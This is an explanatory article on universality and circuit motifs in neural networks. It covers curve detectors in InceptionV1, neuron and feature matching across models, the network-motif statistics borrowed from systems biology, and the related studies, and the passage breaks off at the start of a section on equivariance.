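# Circuit motifs and universality in neural networks: curve detectors, induction heads and branch specialisation

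## What circuits, motifs and universality mean

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal parts. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose its layout and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training starts from random values and adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors. Two networks that start from different random values (different seeds) end up with different numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, study whether the networks' internal parts also differ.

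### Neurons, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The function that replaces negative totals with zero is called a ReLU, and it is the most common of several used for this step in image networks. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Activity in an earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

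Much of the early work on universality concerns InceptionV1, a network from Google that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough that the online journal Distill ran a series of articles aiming to go through them one at a time. Its main layers are convolutions, in which each neuron covers a small patch of the image and the network reuses the same weights at every position. A detector that works in the top left corner therefore works in the middle too. The connection between two such neurons is a small grid of weights, for instance five by five, and positions in the grid correspond to positions in the patch. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars. It is excited by car windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

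A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one layer as two additions, h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where h is the stream entering the layer and a rescaling step is left out. Since layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added so far.

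The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in this formula is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position it can read. When a position's key matches the query well, the head gives that position a large share of its attention and copies information from it into the current position's stream. One set of weights, the QK (query-key) circuit, determines where the head reads, and another, the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what it copies.

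A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest case one neuron represents one feature, but often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues therefore define features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is a special case. A network can then represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes curved shapes in activation space, and they require that changing a feature's activity change the model's behaviour accordingly.

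A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation. For example, the car detector forms a circuit with its window and wheel detectors. In work on language models, the nodes of a circuit are often whole attention heads or MLP blocks, because researchers can switch these off and see what stops working before they know what features pass through them.

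### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, built a research programme on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be studied rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called all three speculative and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biology has kept two of Schwann's claims, but the other turned out to be badly wrong.

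"Zoom In" gives stronger support for its claims about features and circuits than for its claim about universality. For the first two, it draws on thousands of hours of inspecting neurons and gives seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really do detect curves. For universality, it offers only evidence that it describes as anecdotal. Curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, appeared in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of such features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

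All of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and the features are in their early layers. Recurrence is least surprising there, because researchers already accepted that the first layer of nearly any vision model learns Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and angle. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true but left open whether most features recur or only a few low-level visual ones do.

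They also said that better evidence would come from characterising several features closely, then showing that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, researchers would find the matching features over several layers of each model and show that the same weight structure forms between them every time. This standard is demanding because it requires a detailed study of each model before the comparison can begin. Three years later, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Toy Model of Universality* that nobody had yet systematically studied how well mechanistic explanations carry over from one model to another.

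Universality matters a good deal to circuits research. Olah and colleagues thought that if it held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features and find its entries in model after model. If it were mostly false, circuits research would still be possible, but researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

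### Matching neurons by correlation

The question is older than circuits research. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet using a slightly modified AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The networks differed only in their random starting values, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

It would be pointless to compare the twelfth neuron of one network with the twelfth of another. Anyone can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Li and colleagues had to find each neuron's partner first. They ran a standard set of test images through the networks, recorded the activity of every neuron, and calculated the correlation between each neuron i in one network and each neuron j in the same layer of another:

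c = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here X and Y are the activities of the two neurons, μ their averages, σ their standard deviations, and E the average over all images and positions. The result is 1 if the two activities rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Scale doesn't affect the result, so a neuron that responds twice as strongly as its partner still matches it. They then paired the neurons in two ways. In the first, they matched each neuron with its best partner, even if that partner was already taken. In the second, they gave every neuron its own partner, choosing the pairs to maximise the total correlation.

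Many neurons had a nearly perfect match, but the share with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. When Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relations, the best and worst matches looked much the same as before.

A neuron without a partner may still correspond to several neurons in the other network. For example, one network might use six neurons for types of human face and the other five, so one-to-one matching would leave one neuron unmatched. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each neuron's activation in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. The map used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each neuron in the first layer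 and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably but not others, and that small groups of neurons in different networks cover the same range of variation but divide it up differently.

Olah and colleagues found such results suggestive but not decisive, because neurons that represent different things can still correlate if those things tend to occur together in natural photographs. For example, a neuron that detects fur texture and one that detects a dog's body will both respond to most photographs of dogs. To tell them apart, researchers need to test them on images made for the purpose, such as fur without a dog, or examine the weights that feed into them.

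Neuron matching can also underestimate how much models share. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 language models trained from different seeds, but points out that polysemantic neurons may conceal features the models share. Later comparisons found much more similarity by using sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that separate mixed activity into individual features. A count of matching neurons is therefore a poor guide to the number of matching features, since it can be too high or too low.

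### Motifs, with and without a baseline

*Zoom In* calls patterns that recur within networks "motifs", a term it credits to systems biology. In that field, *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) defined motifs as patterns of connection that occur in a network significantly more often than in randomised versions of it.

They reduced gene regulation, nervous systems, food webs, electronic circuits and part of the World Wide Web to the same form, a set of nodes joined by arrows. A program then counted every pattern of three connected nodes, of which there are 13 kinds, and every pattern of four, of which there are 199. A raw count says little, because a network with a few very busy nodes will contain certain patterns in large numbers whatever it is for. Milo and colleagues therefore shuffled the arrows, usually a thousand times over, in such a way that each node kept its number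 of incoming and outgoing arrows, and counted again. For four-node patterns the shuffling also preserved the counts of all three-node patterns, so that a large pattern could not qualify merely by containing a common small one. A pattern passed if the probability of finding it at least as often in a shuffled network was below 0.01. They expressed the size of the excess as a Z-score:

Z = (count in the real network − average count in shuffled networks) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

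The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Y and both X and Y act on Z. It occurs 40 times in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, compared with 7 ± 3 times in the shuffled versions, and 70 times in that of yeast, compared with 11 ± 4. The relative excess is far smaller in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, where the loop occurs 125 times, compared with 90 ± 10. Milo and colleagues suggested that the loop lets a network respond to lasting signals and ignore brief fluctuations. They also warned that their test would miss patterns that matter for function but occur no more often than expected by chance.

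Whether a pattern counts as a motif depends on which features of the network the shuffling preserves. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in a comment on *Network Motifs*, laid out 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to connect than distant ones. This procedure doesn't favour any pattern for its function, yet all three motifs they had taken from the worm's nervous system were significant when they compared the network with 2,000 shuffled versions. Real neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours, so the worm's motifs may be a by-product of anatomy. The evidence from gene networks has held up better. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) used a different statistical model and again found the feed-forward loop over-represented in *E. coli* and yeast.

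Interpretability researchers adopted the word "motif" without the test that went with it, a comparison with randomised networks. In *Zoom In*, a motif is a recurring abstract pattern in circuits. One example is equivariance, in which rotating the input moves the response from one detector in a set to the next. Olah and colleagues reported finding the same patterns repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models, but they did not compare the counts with those in networks with shuffled weights, so nobody knows how many would appear by chance. This is perhaps a small worry for equivariance, because random numbers are very unlikely to produce a whole set of weight grids that turn in step with the detectors they connect. In another pattern, "unioning over cases", separate detectors (for dog heads facing left and facing right, for instance) feed one detector that accepts either. Chance is a bigger worry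 here, because any neuron with positive weights from two others looks a little like this pattern.

The biological test for motifs can be applied to artificial networks. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) trained a tiny classifier, with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons, on two artificial data sets and calculated Z-scores for its connection patterns. The same two four-node patterns stood out under all three methods they tried for setting the starting weights, although the choice of method could also strongly bias the final pattern. *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks* (2024) applies the test to 350 networks that keep only some of their connections, comparing each with 1,000 random networks. Both papers count connections between units regardless of what those units respond to. To build a baseline for the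 motifs in *Zoom In*, researchers would have to count patterns among features that someone has already interpreted, which is much harder.

Since 2020, "motif" has been used more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) applies it to any repeated pattern, feature or circuit that emerges across different models and tasks, and gives curve detectors, induction circuits and branch specialisation as examples. These are very different things. Curve detectors are a family of features in one layer that respond to curves at different angles. An induction head is a single attention head that works in a circuit with another head in an earlier layer to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Branch specialisation is a large-scale arrangement in which features of one type gather in one of a network's parallel branches. *Branch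 Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) compares studying individual circuits to studying tiny veins, and asks whether networks also have something like organs. Of the well-known examples, only equivariance is a motif in the narrow sense, a pattern of connections that could join detectors of curves, edges or anything else that comes in different orientations.

Another drawback of the loose definition is that it makes motifs universal by definition. In the narrow sense, a motif can recur a hundred times in one network and be absent from another.

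### Five ways for two networks to be the same

The field has no clear definition of what kind of structure should be universal, or at what level of abstraction to look for it, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Researchers have called two networks "the same" on at least five different grounds, and showing that networks match on one is often no evidence that they match on another.

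Two networks have the *same feature* if each contains a neuron or a direction that responds to the same property of the input, even on inputs designed to expose a difference. Correlated activity is a first approximation to this.

Two networks may have the *same weights between features*, meaning that each builds the later feature from the same earlier ones, with the same layout of excitation and inhibition. Only this pattern has to match, not the exact numbers, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks can also compute the same feature with different circuits, and Chughtai and colleagues give induction heads as an example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) similarly distinguishes heads that only attend to the same positions in different models from heads whose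 QK and OV circuits also agree.

Two networks may follow the *same algorithm*, meaning that they go through the same steps at some level of description, though different features and weights carry them out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* claims this about networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face. The level of description is hard to choose, because at a high enough level any two networks that give the right answers follow the same algorithm, and the claim becomes trivial.

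Researchers often distinguish weak from strong universality. Bereska and Gavves define weak universality as models converging on analogous solutions with varying features and circuits, and strong universality as the same core features and circuits arising every time. Barez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, using weak universality for shared algorithms and strong universality for shared representations. They judge the weak form better supported, because the similarity measures behind much of the evidence for the strong form have proved fragile.

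Two networks may also have a part in the *same place*, meaning the same layer, the same branch, or, if one network has more layers, the same relative depth. Li and colleagues assumed this when they compared only neurons in the same layer. They would have counted a feature as missing from both networks if one formed it in its third layer and the other in its fourth.

Finally, the parts of different networks may have the *same order of appearance* during training. Networks can match in every other respect even if their parts formed in different orders, and can still end up with different weights if the order was the same. Checking the order requires copies of each network saved at many points during training. Li and colleagues compared only finished networks and left this question to future work.

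## Curve detectors in vision models

Curve detectors are neurons that respond to curved lines and edges, and they are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. Google's engineers trained the network only to classify photographs, and the curve detectors formed during training. They make a good test case because they fall between features that nearly all researchers accept, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubt, such as detectors for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels.

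The best-known curve detectors are ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short). Olah and colleagues found that they respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, though they tolerate a wide range of sizes. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation. As a curve turns away from that orientation, the neuron's response fades and the next detector's response grows, so together the ten cover every orientation, apart from a few gaps. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference, though the response is slightly stronger when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. Neurons for straight lines or sharp corners don't count as curve detectors, and neither do neurons that combine curves into shapes such as circles or spirals.

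### Testing the neurons with images

A curve detector must fire because of curves themselves, not because of something that tends to appear alongside them. It should respond to many kinds of curve and to nothing unrelated. To form a family, the ten neurons should also detect rotated versions of the same feature. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons meet these conditions. Four rely on the neurons' responses to images: feature visualisation, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning. The other three rely on the network's weights: how it builds the detectors, how later layers use them, and whether a person can write a working copy by hand.

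In feature visualisation, a program changes an image little by little to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, the result is always a curve, even when the OpenAI team added a term that rewarded varied images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity, so curves must cause the response. However, the method only shows what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and the neuron could still respond weakly to something quite different.

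The team recorded the responses of one curve detector, neuron 3b:379, to the photographs in ImageNet. It fires in about 11% of cases, and strong responses are exponentially rarer than weak ones. Its average activation before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually far from firing. One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, because a random sample would have included almost no strong responses.

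The labels matched the neuron's responses well. It responded most strongly to curves in the right orientation, and its weaker responses were often to curves that were too flat, slightly tilted or broken by an angle. Straight lines and images without arcs mostly gave totals near zero. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's own orientation gave the most negative totals.

Many images that made the neuron fire weakly did not seem to contain a curve at all. Nearly all of the neuron's activity is weak, so a simple count of firings makes curves look unimportant. The team preferred to multiply each activation level x by its probability p(x), which gives that level's contribution to the neuron's expected value, or average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

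The team thought the other 45% could consist of labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for this, because when they drew the features in the previous layer that had contributed to each response, faint curves appeared for many of the images labelled as unrelated. The labeller had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and found it hard to tell whether a faint curve was real. But the drawings aren't independent of the neuron. Many of the features in them are themselves early curve detectors, so a drawing could show a curve where a person would see none in the photograph.

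Photographs also can't show whether a neuron responds to curves or to the objects that contain them. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, but it is not a clock detector, because it also responds strongly to synthetic images of plain curves. The team drew these curves in many orientations and radii, and the most effective one raised the neuron's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

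Straight edges in the right orientation produced a weak response, so the neuron might respond to any shape with that orientation. To test this, the team drew angles and gradually rounded them, and the response grew as the corners became rounder. The response to edges and angles therefore looks like a partial match to a curve and is unlikely to be a separate function. The tests couldn't cover every possible shape, so they don't rule out a rare exception.

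To test joint tuning, the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to fire. This would not happen if the ten neurons detected different kinds of curved object.

### Fragility and combing

The drawn curves also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift a detector's response by several standard deviations. The tests varied only these two properties, and an image has thousands of pixels that could change, so many other small changes probably have large effects too. The term "curve detector" therefore describes how these neurons respond across many images, but doesn't guarantee how they will respond to any single one.

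Another oddity is "combing", in which curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This might help with real objects, such as spoked wheels, clocks with marks around the rim, or fur. The short lines might also increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. Or combing may only be a side effect of how the network stops the detectors from responding to textures made of parallel lines.

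The team did not favour any of these explanations, but which one is correct matters for universality, because combing appears in the curve detectors of many models, including some trained on Places365. If combing is useful, it may recur only because the models were trained on images of similar objects. If it is a side effect of the wiring, then the curve detectors in different models are probably built in similar ways.

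### How InceptionV1 builds a curve detector

The network builds curve detectors in stages. Its first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and detectors for contrasting colours. The second layer combines Gabor filters into edge detectors that respond whichever side of the edge is darker and tolerate small shifts in its position. The third joins short edges into lines and tiny curves. Fuller curve detectors appear in the fourth layer, 3a, and the fifth layer, 3b, combines these with line detectors to form its ten curve detectors.

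The step from 3a to 3b shows the mechanism most clearly. At position p in the image, a neuron in 3b computes roughly

total(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_d W_c(d) · a_c(p + d)

Here a_c is the activity of detector c in 3a, d runs over the positions of a five-by-five grid, W_c(d) is the weight at that position, and b is a constant.

The weights from the early detector with the same orientation as the neuron in 3b are positive along an arc on the grid and negative or close to zero around it. If they were positive everywhere, any cluster of small curves would excite the neuron. The neuron receives the most excitation when the early detector fires at every point along the arc, which happens when the image contains a longer curve of that shape. Olah and colleagues call the short stretch of curve at each point a "tangent curve".

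The weights from the early detector turned by 180 degrees also follow the arc, but they are negative, so a bowl shape suppresses a detector that an arch excites. If the early detector's orientation differs by only a few degrees, its weights are positive but often stronger on the side of the arc that it fits better.

Curve detectors in the third layer and in 3a also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, an effect the team called "echoes". The ten neurons in 3b have no echoes, and the inhibition may explain this difference.

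*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights between early and late curve detectors at four orientations, 90 degrees apart. Each late detector has the same pattern of excitation and inhibition, rotated to match its own orientation. The paper uses these four orientations because they are evenly spaced and their weights are clean, so the weights for other curve detectors are probably messier.

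The formula simplifies what the network does. Between 3a and 3b, the network compresses its features into fewer channels and then applies the five-by-five weights. To get a single grid for each pair of neurons, researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU between them. The curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

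Even so, the weights provide evidence that the images can't. If something unrelated to curves also made these neurons fire, it would need substantial weights of its own, and the team saw no sign of any. The next layer provides further evidence, because its neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the arrangement one would expect if these really detect curves.

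The remaining argument comes from *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reconstructed the curve detectors in an artificial network, setting the weights by hand without copying them from InceptionV1. The network has about 50,000 parameters and follows the same stages as InceptionV1, from Gabor filters to lines and early curves to full curves. The work was manageable because the circuit is nearly the same at every orientation (an example of equivariance), so they had to understand only one copy and rotate it. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do.

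The reconstruction shows that the mechanism is enough to detect drawn curves. However, the artificial neurons handle colour and texture less well, which suggests that InceptionV1 also uses something else. Some of the small unexplained weights may be part of it.

### Curve detectors spread over several neurons

When the team plotted the responses of the ten neurons around a circle, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly fill the gaps. This is what one would expect from superposition, where some curve features may share neurons with other features instead of having their own.

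To look for such features, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i across the neurons and fᵢ(x) is its strength for this input. During training, a penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. For 3b, Gorton used the branch that contains most of the curve detectors and allowed eight times as many features as neurons. Training continued until the autoencoder had processed five billion samples of activity.

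Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron detected.

Neuron 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors, split mainly into three features: a curve in one orientation, a curve in the other, and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activity of the double curve feature fell, while the activity of the two single curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, since the trend comes from only three autoencoders and one neuron. Gorton presents the findings as examples, not as a systematic survey.

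The OpenAI team identified ten curve neurons in 3b, but the layer may have a different number of curve features. Researchers should therefore compare features across networks, because matching individual neurons could miss curve features that two networks share.

Counting autoencoder features instead has problems too, because the count can depend on the dictionary size and penalty strength. It also depends on which neurons the autoencoder covers. Gorton later found that many features in 3b extend over several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss some of them. It would be fairer to check whether two networks cover the same range of orientations and respond to drawn curves in the same way, however many neurons or features each uses.

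### Curve detectors in other models

The original evidence for curve detectors in other models is much weaker than the evidence for those in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues saw them in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50, the models trained on Places365, and plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch on ImageNet, but they identified all of these by eye. A feature visualisation is reasonable evidence that a neuron responds to curves, but it can't show whether the neuron has a secondary function, whether its family covers all orientations, or whether its weights form the same arcs.

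The team planned to answer such questions in three articles on curve detectors, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuit and a comparison between models. The comparison seems never to have appeared, as only the first two are among the nine articles Distill lists in its series on circuits. *Zoom In* proposed a demanding test, which was to find the same features and the same weights across many models. That test therefore remains undone for curve detectors, the paper's leading example.

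Olah and colleagues describe another case in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was abysmal, but it learned counterparts of several families in 3b, including curve detectors. This is stronger evidence than simply finding the features in another network, because the researchers had reason to expect them before they looked. However, the design guaranteed that any such feature would come in every orientation, so only the appearance of curve detectors counts as evidence.

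Vision transformers are a more telling case because they lack the small sliding grids from which InceptionV1 builds its curves. They cut an image into patches and process them with attention, much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of such a model. Its tuning plot, of the same kind the OpenAI team had used, shows that each feature responded consistently to one angle and that together the features covered the whole range.

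This is better evidence than a picture because it tests both how the units respond to orientation and how well the family covers the range of orientations. It also suggests that curve detectors don't depend on convolution. At most, though, the tuning plots show that the two networks have the same feature, not that the transformer computes it in the same way. It would be surprising if the weights matched closely, since the architectures are so different.

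### Matching features automatically

Researchers have since compared vision models on a larger scale, using methods that find matching features without anyone naming them first. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared eight models with different designs and tasks. Three generate images, and the other five analyse them. Those five include classifiers, models trained without labels and one trained on images with captions.

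One of the generators produced 1,600 images, and the researchers recorded how every neuron responded at every position, both in the generator and in the models that analysed its images. They then correlated the neurons' activity, much as Li and colleagues had done in 2015, except that they compared neurons from any layer with neurons from any other and accepted a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. To find features common to several models, they looked for neurons that all matched the same neuron in the generator.

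Typically around 50 shared concepts emerged, including outlines, shading, skin tone, heads and hands, though these models have many thousands of neurons. Correlation can mislead because two different things may often occur together. To check for this, the researchers could use the generator to search for new images that activated a single matched pair and see what the images had in common. One pair that might have seemed to detect hats turned out to respond to the colour red. The same approach can't establish whether a matched pair for outlines consists of true curve detectors, which would require testing both neurons on curves of known orientation and radius.

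A follow-up looked at what happens as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched image generators with three families of vision models, using 50,000 generated images for each comparison. The models had between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. This time two neurons matched only if each was the other's single closest partner. The number of matches R followed

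R = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons brings only about four times as many matches. The shared neurons therefore grow in number while their share of the network shrinks.

Mutual matching will always find some pairs, so the researchers also applied it to untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches and no consistent growth with size, so the trend is very unlikely to come from the matching method alone. The sightings of curve detectors lacked this sort of baseline.

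Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model of superposition. They rank features by importance, with the importance of feature r proportional to r^(−β) for some β greater than 1. They let sᵣ measure how far the feature dominates the neuron that represents it best. A network with N neurons can give only a limited number of features a clean neuron, so the best allocation maximises

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

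where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature is worth more than further cleaning a good one. In the solution, sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β), which is slower than N. Important features thus get neurons of their own, which other networks are likely to share, while the rest remain in mixtures that differ from network to network. The measured values of α would correspond to a β of roughly 1.4 to 2.

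This model also predicts that the shared neurons become cleaner as networks grow. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most excited each of several hundred neurons and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. For larger networks, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the others. The test relies on GPT-5.4's judgement and on only the strongest responses, which, as with 3b:379, are a small part of what a neuron does. The researchers also assumed that training finds the best allocation, without deriving this from how training works.

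The model fits what Gorton found in InceptionV1, where some curve orientations have neurons of their own and others are mixed. It also means that neuron matching finds mainly the features that are easiest to find. To include features in superposition, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for three models at once: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. At each step, they took the activity of one model, chosen at random, and converted it into a few active features. From these features alone, they then tried to reconstruct the activity of all three models. The training reduced the total error,

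L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

where Z holds the features computed from the chosen model, A⁽ʲ⁾ is the activity of model j on the same images, and D⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of directions that turns the features back into that activity.

"Curves" was one of the shared features. When the researchers generated an image to activate it in each model, curves appeared in all three, though DinoV2 responded more strongly, especially to large curves. These features come from the models' final layers, whereas InceptionV1 forms its curve detectors in early layers. A feature for curves in general also differs from a family with one detector for each orientation. The result supports the claim that models represent curves, but gives little evidence about whether they have the same curve detectors.

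Over 1,000 of the features fired about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same parts of the same images. Only 27% of firings in DinoV2 coincided with firings in both other models, compared with 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the vision transformer. Among the hundred or so most important features, the share was above half. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features contribute more to the reconstruction if they often fire together across models. Part of this link is automatic, because their measure of importance rises with a feature's average activity, and a feature that fires more often has more chances to fire at the same time as its counterparts.

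A harder problem is that the training rewards shared features. To see how many would appear without that reward, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared the directions of its features with those in the shared dictionary. They counted a match when the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, exceeded 0.5. The share of features that matched was 38% for the vision transformer, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP, while random directions produced no matches.

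Thasarathan and colleagues take the remainder as a sign that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. Joint training may also create features that help reconstruct all three models' activations but are important to none of the models, so the features that appear under both kinds of training are the safest evidence for universality. Other features fired only in DinoV2, such as ones for lines converging in the distance, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. DinoV2 learns partly by matching different views of the same image, which may make such geometric cues useful.

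### Similar representations, different predictions

If networks shared most of their features and circuits, one might expect them to give similar answers. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this for adversarially robust models, which are trained on images with the kind of tiny, deliberate changes that easily fool ordinary image models. The fragility of curve detectors may be a small-scale version of ordinary models' vulnerability to these changes. Jones and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that robust models all learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or starting values.

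On ImageNet, Klabunde and colleagues confirmed that representations grew more similar as robustness increased, using four measures that each capture a different aspect of similarity. The pattern was not consistent on CIFAR-10 or a smaller, 100-category version of ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the predictions of more robust models matched less often. Robust models tend to be less accurate, which leaves more room for disagreement, but their predictions differed far more than the differences in accuracy required.

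To find the cause, the researchers compared photographs on which two models agreed and photographs on which they disagreed. By three of the four measures, the models' representations were slightly more similar where they disagreed. The researchers then replaced each model's final layer, which turns representations into categories, with a new one trained in the same way for each model. Agreement rose above its original level, even though accuracy fell. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise in the final layer.

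A different test gave more support for convergence. Klabunde and colleagues altered images to contain the features one model relied on, then showed them to another model. The models' representations and predictions on these images became more similar as robustness increased, though clear differences remained. The researchers conclude that networks are partly universal in some settings. Because they measured representations just before the final layer, their results are not direct evidence about curve detectors. The results do show that a high similarity score for a whole layer is poor evidence that two networks work the same way.

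### Curvature neurons in the visual cortex

Curve detectors may also exist in brains. Some neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual cortex, respond selectively to curved contours, and experiments on such neurons inspired the drawn curves that the OpenAI team used on InceptionV1. Combing may also have a counterpart in V4. Another group used a method similar to feature visualisation on a V4 neuron, and one of the images that activated it most strongly was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. The OpenAI team called this weak evidence, which is reasonable because it comes from a single neuron.

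So far, curve detectors can be compared with neurons in the brain only by what they respond to, because researchers can read every weight in InceptionV1 but have no such record of the connections behind a neuron in V4. Sensitivity to curvature may also begin earlier in the brain and arise in a different way. *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex* (Citti and Liontou, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of curvature-sensitive cells in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The model describes these cells as Gabor-type filters, whereas InceptionV1 needs several layers after its Gabor filters to form the curve detectors in 3b.

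## The first named motifs: equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition

Olah and colleagues named three motifs in *Zoom In*: equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an example of equivariance, since their weights are roughly rotated copies of one another.

### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

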